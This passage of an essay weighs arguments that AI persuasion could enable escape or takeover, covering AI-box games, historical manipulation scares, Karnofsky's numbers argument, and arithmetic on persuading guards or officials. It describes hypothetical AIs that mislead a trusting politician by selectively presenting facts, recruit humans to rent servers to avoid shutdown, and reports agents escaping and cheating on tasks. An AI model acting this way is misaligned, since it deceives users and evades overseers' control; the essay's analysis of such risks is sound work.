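They start from the same experiment but end up differing by a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the disagreement comes from the effect of cost, which the box games provide the least evidence about.

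Scenario writers have to make assumptions about all four quantities, usually through the plot. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar complaint about the story at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI named Sable takes over the world. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power and that Sable gets past one obstacle after another when its success at each is far from guaranteed. His examples are mostly about computer security and laboratories, but the complaint applies just as well to a scene in which a guard gives in, since convincing dialogue shows only that the author can write it.

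### Whether the story could be proved wrong

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the harsher charge that no evidence could ever count against the stories Yudkowsky and Soares tell. The three have an interest in the matter, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof from a superintelligence that already exists. But they argue that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable".

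They are criticizing the theory that AIs will have alien motives, not any claim about persuasion. They compare the theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. His friendliness so far can't rule this out, but the suspicion isn't plausible without some specific evidence.

The charge does fit the strong version of the persuasion argument, because that version claims only that some possible machine could talk a resolute guard into opening the door. One success would prove this, but no number of failures can refute it, since a defender can always say that the machine wasn't intelligent enough. Nor can any number of failures prove the opposite claim, that no machine could ever do it, though one success would refute it.

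By the usual standards of science, this makes the sceptic's claim the better hypothesis, because evidence could prove it wrong. Unfortunately, the event that would do so might be the catastrophe itself. A claim can also be hard to test and still be true. Someone in 1900 who said that a bomb could destroy a city couldn't have named an experiment that would prove him wrong, but he would have been right. Great confidence in a claim that nobody can check ought to arouse suspicion. Yudkowsky's 2002 statement, with its "probably", is more open to this objection than the "Maybe, maybe not" of his 2025 book.

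The moderate version is much easier to test. If greater capability brings greater influence, newer models should start to beat champion debaters even when held to the debaters' speed and length, and should get people to make bigger sacrifices. If several generations pass without either result, that will count against the moderate version. Barnett and colleagues could fairly ask its supporters to say in advance how many generations they would need to see.

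Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, can now be roughly compared with a real one. Kraus notes that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training, just before it begins to take over the world. Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, but Claude did not go on to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares offered Sable as an illustration, not a forecast, so this doesn't refute them. It does show that a capability can arrive without the things that accompany it in a story.

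### Earlier fears of mass manipulation

People have feared irresistible persuasion before, and researchers have had time to check some of those fears.

In 1957, the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said that popcorn sales had risen by more than half. The news caused alarm, and Britain soon banned such advertising from television. In 1958, Canada's public broadcaster flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a popular programme, and telephone use didn't rise. The broadcaster invited viewers to guess the message. Almost 500 wrote in and none guessed correctly, but nearly half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn. Vicary admitted in 1962 that he had collected too little data to mean anything.

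The scare had a small basis in fact. In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues found that flashing an iced tea brand's name made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty.

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to describe Chinese communist methods of indoctrination. The word became famous after the Korean War, when 21 American prisoners refused to go home and many people feared that the communists had learned to replace a person's beliefs. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners and found more familiar methods, such as hunger, isolation, punishment and group pressure. These methods often made prisoners obey but seldom changed their beliefs for long, and more than 4,000 prisoners did go home. The CIA spent years looking for a reliable technique, using drugs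 and hypnosis, sometimes on people without their knowledge. The agency destroyed most of its files on this work in 1973, but nothing in the surviving files suggests that it found one.

The fear returned in the 1970s with new religious movements. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church (the "Moonies") in Britain in 1979. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who joined left within a few years. Recruiting about one in ten is still remarkable for a weekend with strangers, though the people who came were not a random sample of the British public.

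People now apply the word "brainwashing" to chatbots. abramdemski, a LessWrong user, passed on a story from an acquaintance who thought GPT-4o was good enough at "brainwashing" to take ordinary people and "totally rewrite their priorities". The acquaintance may have seen something real and distressing. But we can't tell from the story how many users changed in this way, or how many would have done so without the chatbot. Users who want GPT-4o back also haven't necessarily been brainwashed by it.

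The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected and feared that as his field learned how rewards shape behaviour, rulers would gain the kind of hold over whole populations that Hitler had. He wanted well-meaning people to use the knowledge first. His methods do work in the right setting. In the 1960s, patients in an Illinois mental hospital did more jobs around the ward when they earned tokens they could exchange for things they wanted. When the tokens no longer depended on the work, most of the work stopped. The staff could do this because they controlled nearly everything the patients might want. Governments seldom control that much, and the method is closer to trade than to persuasion.

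Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge. In 2018 a former employee described how the company had used such data to build psychological profiles of American voters. Many people concluded that it had won the 2016 presidential election for Donald Trump, but nobody has shown that the profiles changed the result. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly in common use and that its own staff had doubted some of its claims.

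An experiment published in 2017 by Sandra Matz and colleagues suggests why both sides could find support in personality-targeted advertising. The researchers showed about 3.1 million Facebook users beauty advertisements, some of which matched the user's personality. People who saw a matching advertisement were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as people who saw one that didn't match. But the whole campaign produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people.

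In all four cases, the feared technique was weak, or worked only on people who were already inclined that way or whose surroundings someone else controlled. People may be prone to such fears because they think others are more gullible than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. The gatekeepers in the box games showed it too. The one who lost to pinkgothic had estimated that a real AI would have a 25 per cent chance of persuading him and an 80 per cent chance of persuading the average person.

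Fears of manipulation are sometimes justified. These cases are famous partly because the fears were overblown, so they are a biased sample. Propaganda sometimes has terrible effects. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that radio broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the violence of the Rwandan genocide. The record is a good reason to distrust vivid stories about new techniques, but it is much weaker evidence about a persuader more intelligent than its audience, because it contains no examples of one.

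Intuition has also erred in the other direction, by badly underestimating what an ordinary person can get others to do. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Psychiatrists predicted that about one person in 1,000 would continue to the highest shock. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 did. Some of them probably suspected that the shocks weren't real, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The situation mattered more than the experimenter's eloquence, since he had hardly any arguments, only a laboratory, an air of authority and a few stock phrases such as "Please continue".

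### Ten words

Sceptics rely on intuition too. Bryan Caplan, whom the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced on its podcast as pretty sceptical about the dangers of AI, is sure that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Nobody has measured that either, and no one could test more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives about 10^43 strings of ten.

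Caplan's own reading gives him some evidence. Someone who reads for an hour a day for 40 years takes in about 200 million words, or 20 million ten-word strings, without being killed by any of them. But hardly any of those strings were meant to harm the reader, and no superintelligence wrote them, so they are weak evidence about the most dangerous sentence that anyone could find. A better reason to agree with Caplan is that no one can do much with ten words. His claim is only about himself, not about people already in despair, whom a cruel message can endanger.

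Caplan's confidence doesn't automatically extend to longer conversations. No mind could persuade anyone of much with a single letter of the alphabet, while ordinary people transform one another's lives over years of friendship or marriage. Somewhere between these extremes, skill begins to matter a great deal. Caplan chose a case near the short end, where he is almost certainly safe, but the box games last two hours, and a real guard might talk to an AI every day. How safe he would be in longer conversations depends on the same four quantities that the pessimists haven't measured.

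### Tests that nobody may run

Defenders of the strong version have a fair excuse for some of the missing data, because the machine they describe doesn't exist yet. If it did, no ethics committee would approve an experiment in which it tried to ruin someone. Milgram's experiment would be very hard to get approved today. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues explained the procedures and risks to people beforehand, and afterwards told them who had been persuading them and which answers were correct. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) were warned about contentious content and could stop at any time. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate GPT-4 or another person, and described the setting as "controlled, harmless".

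These protections are right, but each removes part of what people fear. Someone who can leave whenever they like is harder to wear down. Telling people the truth afterwards may undo a false belief before they act on it. In a harmless setting, giving in has no serious consequences, so the experiment can't show whether people would still give in if it did.

The excuse applies only to full-strength tests. Researchers could raise the stakes of an act in steps and measure how fast the effect falls, without ever reaching stakes that would really hurt anyone. Engineers can assess a reactor's safety without causing a meltdown, because they can test the parts and rely on well-established physics for the rest. Persuasion has no equally reliable theory, since the mathematics of Bayesian persuasion sets limits only for an idealised listener. Extrapolating from small stakes to large ones would therefore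 still be partly a guess, though a much better one than a guess from no data.

How much the lack of evidence counts against the strong version depends on whether anyone would have seen evidence if it were true. In symbols, where "possible" means that irresistible persuasion is possible for some future machine,

odds after = odds before × P(no sign yet, if possible) / P(no sign yet, if impossible).

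Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such persuasion is impossible and that it is possible but needs a machine far beyond those of 2026. If it is impossible, there will certainly be no sign of it in 2026. If it needs a far more capable machine, the chance of seeing no sign yet is still, say, 95 per cent. Seeing no sign therefore moves the odds that it is possible from 1 to 0.95, and the probability from 50 to about 49 per cent. So the absence of hypnotic chatbots in 2026 is hardly any evidence that such persuasion is impossible. It would be much stronger evidence against a prediction that a machine of about today's ability would be enough.

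By the same reasoning, pessimists can't treat the absence of a disproof as support. They can infer from the box games that some confident people are wrong about what they would refuse to do, and from Milgram that outside experts can be wrong about this too. Neither gives them a probability that a real guard would let an AI out. Sceptics can infer from the earlier scares that a frightening account of a new technique deserves little trust until someone measures the effect, but they can't infer that the effect must be small no matter who does the persuading. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is premature, but he also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. He writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

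That last point is about what to do, and it needs much less evidence than a forecast does. One of datawitch's readers observed that people at AI companies already read a model's output and decide whether to approve it for contact with the world. He suspected that many of these reviewers believe they couldn't be talked into a wrong decision. A company can stop relying on one reviewer's certainty about this even if it doesn't think its reviewers would probably fail.

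## Whether the danger needs a large gap

A pessimist can drop the claim that AI will far exceed human intelligence and still argue that persuasive AI is dangerous. The argument then depends more on the sufficiency premise, that the influence gained would be enough. Some human persuaders have gained enough influence to do terrible things, so an AI might not have to be much more persuasive than they were, or more persuasive at all.

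### Working through human leaders

*slightly super persuasion will do* argues that a superintelligence could take over a major state through a human ally, since Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon each took over one with only a human brain. It could support many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and give more help to those who made progress. The writer thinks an AI would probably have much quicker routes to power, and offers this one only as a minimum for what it could do.

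A dictator's power would probably be enough for such an AI. Dictators have to keep their generals and officials on their side, but Stalin could still order his country to build an atomic bomb, and he had one by 1949. An ally with that much power could build the robots and factories that would let the AI operate without people.

It is less clear how much these men owed to skill. Hitler's party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932. The Depression, which had put about six million Germans out of work, probably explains more of that rise than any improvement in his speaking. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that older people like him might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, but the tsar fell within two months.

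The writer replies that an AI could also spend years failing until an opportunity came, or could help to destabilise a country. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before they carried them out, and such open ambition is much rarer among ordinary people than among dictators. That is good evidence that ambition helps, but an ambitious person is still unlikely to succeed. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 has such ambitions, that half of all dictators had them, and that one adult in 100 million becomes a dictator. Ambition then multiplies a person's chances by 5,000, but only raises them to one in 20,000. If an AI backed 100 such people, there would be about a 0.5% chance that one would succeed, unless its help made an enormous difference.

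Even then, the AI might not control the winner. In January 1933, Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, helped persuade Germany's president to appoint Hitler chancellor. Papen and his fellow conservatives expected to control Hitler, but within months he could ignore them. An AI could make the same mistake, because a dictator could have it switched off. The AI would be safer if the dictator depended on it, for instance to run the surveillance that kept his officials loyal.

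Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, describes a way to gain power without charisma or a national crisis. He argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find something that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the United States Senate in 1953, when the post carried a lot of blame and little authority. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange them until many had seats they valued more. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators wanted what he could arrange even though they disliked and distrusted him.

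An AI could look for such deals among far more people. The Senate had 96 members in 1953, which makes 4,560 possible pairs and 142,880 groups of three. A million people form about 500 billion pairs. Most of those pairs would have nothing to trade, but no human could check them all.

Part of this is trade, although showing people how a deal would benefit them is also persuasion. Binder's argument doesn't depend on any unknown weakness in the human mind, so it avoids most of the doubts about headroom. But the AI would still have to find deals that clever people have missed, which may require a large capability gap. Johnson's career also suggests that position matters as much as skill. When he became vice president in 1961, he kept his skill and his knowledge of the Senate but had far less influence over it.

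### Rivals who push back

In *slightly super persuasion will do*, a friend of the writer objects that power is like shares in an efficient market. If there were an easy way to get a lot of it, somebody would probably have used it already, and other people resist anyone who seems to be gaining too much. The writer accepts that something like this has usually been true, but points out that revolutions are fairly common and that AI might itself cause a crisis, for instance by putting many people out of work.

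Rivals can also use AI. One reader of the *slightly super persuasion* essay hoped that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and it would be spread more evenly. Another thought power might instead go to the few people who own the expensive machines. Binder similarly worries that although competing AIs would have to offer people better deals, an AI with a small lead could use its profits to increase that lead. He adds that each person may gain from a deal with an AI even if everyone would prefer it to have less power, because someone who refuses loses the whole benefit and barely slows the AI down.

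An AI might avoid much of this competition by persuading the head of an AI company. *slightly super persuasion* predicts that such people will be easier to persuade than most, because they already expect AI to turn out well and tend to favour what they have helped to make. One of them could give the AI access to software that runs almost everywhere and to conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

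The company's government could still intervene. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Routes involving the leader of an AI company account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These are largely gut estimates, and they assume a superintelligence that reliably obeys the people in charge of it. But the government would be much the same obstacle if an AI had persuaded the company's leader to try to take control.

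### An adviser who is usually right

Unlike a guard at a terminal, a politician who asks an AI for advice every morning does not expect it to try to manipulate her. The 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI has often been right about surprising things. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, a colleague's remark, a think tank's report and many emails from voters all seem to confirm it. Most of this evidence comes directly or indirectly from the same AI, and when she asks it for the case against the accusation, it gives her the weakest arguments available.

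The AI can persuade the politician without saying anything brilliant, because believing it has usually worked out well and the people around her believe it too. The essay's author thinks such an AI could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, but doubts that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

It might not even have to lie. Suppose there are 20 equally important facts about the adviser, ten that suggest he is disloyal and ten that suggest he is loyal. Each fact of the first kind doubles the odds that he is disloyal, and each of the second kind halves them. Someone who began with even odds and learned all 20 facts would end with even odds. The AI mentions eight of the facts against him and three of those in his favour. If the politician takes these 11 as a fair selection, she concludes that

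odds of disloyalty = 2^8 / 2^3 = 32 to 1,

or about 97 per cent. She could check every fact and find no mistake. The perfectly rational judge in the model of Bayesian persuasion would have allowed for the way the AI chose the facts, but the politician trusts it not to choose them unfairly.

A second adviser could undo most of the damage. If someone on the accused man's side pointed out the seven missing facts in his favour, the odds would fall to 1 to 4. The AI would then have to bring up the two facts against him that it had held back, and the politician would be back at even odds. So competition can work very well if the other side knows about the accusation, has access to the facts and is heard.

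The essay's author doubts that all of this will usually happen. A second AI might not see what the first one told the politician, or might share its aims. If the two argued in front of her, she might trust the one she was used to. Politicians who checked everything would work more slowly than those who didn't, and might lose to them.

One reader replied that governments already depend on biased experts, such as specialists who exaggerate the threats in their own field. This causes problems, but it hasn't destroyed democracies. The author answered that a human expert seldom influences many decision makers at once, and that politicians still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI might summarise their documents, plan their work and advise their colleagues as well.

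People may also stop trusting an adviser that misleads them. The essay *Language models are persuasive* argues that if models start to spread made-up facts, people will trust them less. The quiz takers seemed to grow wary of Claude, but they had reason to notice that something was wrong. The politician may never find out that the adviser she dismissed was loyal. If the AI slants only one of its 500 recommendations a year, an auditor who examines 50 at random has a one in ten chance of even looking at the slanted one.

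People do catch some errors, though often late. In January 2026, the head of an English police force apologised for an AI error in the evidence behind a ban on Israeli football fans attending a match. The evidence mentioned an earlier visit to Britain by the fans' team. That visit never took place, but the error came to light only after the match.

This argument needs less skill at persuasion than the story of the guard, but it still needs a capability gap. The author has in mind AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and make AI research 100 times faster. The sceptical reader therefore thought the essay was really about the temptation to defer to a very competent AI. That seems right, and it shows how the argument weakens with a smaller gap. People already rely on accountants and mechanics who know more than they do, but they can understand a second opinion. A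 second opinion becomes less useful to the politician as she understands less of what her advisers disagree about.

### How numbers can replace brilliance

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity through their numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the computers that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

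The debating contests fit this picture fairly well, since the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls such limits "artificial constraints". Outside an experiment, an AI could write more than any debater, or talk to a million people at once.

In Karnofsky's account, AIs would use persuasion mainly to get started. People could shut down the AIs by switching off their servers, so the AIs would need computers that nobody else controlled. They could use manipulation, threats or a promise of good treatment later to get human allies to rent property and servers for them. They could then make money, develop weapons and build robots. Nearly anybody with a bank account could rent the servers, so this task is much easier than persuading a particular guard.

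Suppose that an AI has a 2 per cent chance of persuading each of 100 people and needs only one of them. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent.

Now suppose that it needs three particular officials to approve something together, and has a 30 per cent chance with each. It is 15 times as persuasive as before, but the chance that all three agree is only

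0.3^3 = 2.7 per cent.

But people's responses are unlikely to be independent. They read the same news, talk to one another and may all hear the same pitch from copies of the same AI. The table shows the effect of partly or completely linked responses. In the middle row, the AI has a one in five chance of finding a pitch that persuades each of the 100 people with 10 per cent probability, and otherwise persuades none of them. With the officials, it has an even chance of finding one that persuades each of them with 60 per cent probability.

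| How people respond | At least one of 100 agrees (2% each) | All three officials agree (30% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 87% | 2.7% |
| Partly alike | 20% | 11% |
| All exactly alike | 2% | 30% |

Links between people therefore protect them if the AI needs to persuade only one of them, but help the AI if it needs to persuade them all. For example, a committee gives little protection if its members simply follow the chairman.

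It also matters that some people are easier to persuade than others. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 people talk to one of four leading language models about topics such as climate change, and found that the models persuaded only some kinds of people. In the extreme case, two of the 100 people would always agree and the other 98 never would. The average chance of agreement would still be 2 per cent, but an AI that approached everyone would be certain to succeed. Such differences work against the AI when it needs all three officials to agree. If its chances with them are 60, 20 and 10 per cent, the average is still 30 per cent, but the chance that all three agree falls to 1.2 per cent.

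These figures leave out the people who say no and then tell someone. If the AI approaches people one at a time, and each approach also has a 5 per cent chance of producing a report that gets it shut down, the chance that it succeeds before the first report is about

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 29 per cent,

instead of 87. The AI could approach all 100 at once, but then somebody would almost certainly report it. Whether the report came in time would depend on how long the AI needed its new ally to work undisturbed. Renting a server takes minutes, while building an army of robots would take much longer.

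The guards at the terminal can use the same arithmetic. If 100 guards take turns alone, and the AI has a 2 per cent chance of persuading each one, it will probably get out. If they work in 50 pairs and both members of a pair have to agree, its chance of getting out falls to about 2 per cent. But if one member of each pair always does what the other does, the chance is 64 per cent.

Small improvements in persuasion can also have large effects when people pass a message on. Suppose that each supporter of a movement converts 0.95 other people on average. A movement that starts with 1,000 supporters will then stop growing at about 20,000. If an AI makes its message 10 per cent more effective, each supporter converts 1.045 others, and the movement keeps growing until it begins to run out of receptive people. Rival movements could make the same improvement, though, and compete for the same people.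 The largest might still gain most, because they have more money and more data on what works.

Rivalry between AIs is a bigger problem for the argument from numbers. If hundreds of millions of AIs worked for different companies and governments, many of them might help people resist the others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs' goals differed from ours and they were willing to work together against us. That is true, but he assumes that they would cooperate.

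By late 2026 there was some evidence that AIs can cooperate in unwelcome ways. In a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien describe groups of AI agents at OpenAI that escaped onto the internet that summer. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and they chose leaders. This makes it more plausible that copies of one company's AI would cooperate. It is weaker evidence that they would cooperate with a rival company's AIs, since those AIs might gain more by exposing them.

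### Slightly better than the best humans

Linch's December 2026 argument requires AI to be more persuasive than the best humans, but not by a huge margin. Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to reach that level in the near future, and that persuasion would then be a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Many people who work on AI safety see persuasion as one danger among many, but Linch considers it one of the most important and wants much more work on preventing and counteracting it. After the November reports on how fast AI research was speeding up, Linch began to lean towards prioritizing a pause in AI development over this work.

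The forecast that AI will pass the best humans is plausible but unproven, since the slowed-down AI only matched the coached debaters. The claim about takeover is easier to accept if "key" doesn't mean "sufficient". An AI that talks an employee into copying it to an outside computer still needs money, more computers and some way to avoid discovery, which it might get through hacking or research.

Persuasion alone would be a poor basis for a takeover while the AI still needed people to run power stations and factories. It would have to keep millions of them cooperating for years, and the effects measured in the debating contests mostly faded within months. When a reader of *slightly super persuasion will do* asked what such an AI could do with its power, another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, speed up the production of robots and take over once it no longer needed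 people. This plan requires only one falsehood to be widely believed, and many people would like that falsehood to be true.

Linch also worries about harm short of a takeover, which wouldn't require AI to be more persuasive than the best humans. Persuasion at the level of the best humans could spread false beliefs when people need to make good decisions about AI. It could also lock in people's preferences before they have thought them through. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises a related possibility, that AI could do what its developers intended in a narrow sense while its persuasiveness damages people's ability to reflect. Nobody can check a moral argument the way mathematicians can check an AI's proof by computer.

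Human persuaders cause such harm too, but their mistakes differ from one person to the next. If 1,000 advisers make independent errors of about the same size, the error in their average advice is about 32 times smaller than a single adviser's (32 is roughly the square root of 1,000). If those advisers all consult the same AI, its errors don't cancel out. A popular adviser that people seldom question is enough to create this danger, even if it has no hostile aims or great intelligence.

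Without a large gap, the most serious risks arise when the AI can choose among many people, already has someone's trust, or needs to influence millions of people only slightly. It could find somebody to rent it a server, bias the decisions of a minister who trusts it, or spread a comforting but false belief about AI. It might help an ambitious politician take over a state, but that would also require favourable circumstances and some hold over the politician afterwards.

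Without the premise of a large gap, the argument no longer supports the claim that an AI could control any listener in a single conversation. Hitler and Lenin never had that ability, a trusted adviser needs time to earn trust, and a hundred million persuaders of ordinary skill may all fail with the same stubborn man. An AI about as persuasive as Bill Clinton probably couldn't talk a determined guard into opening the door in one evening. It might do better with him over several months, or with whichever of his colleagues was easiest to persuade.
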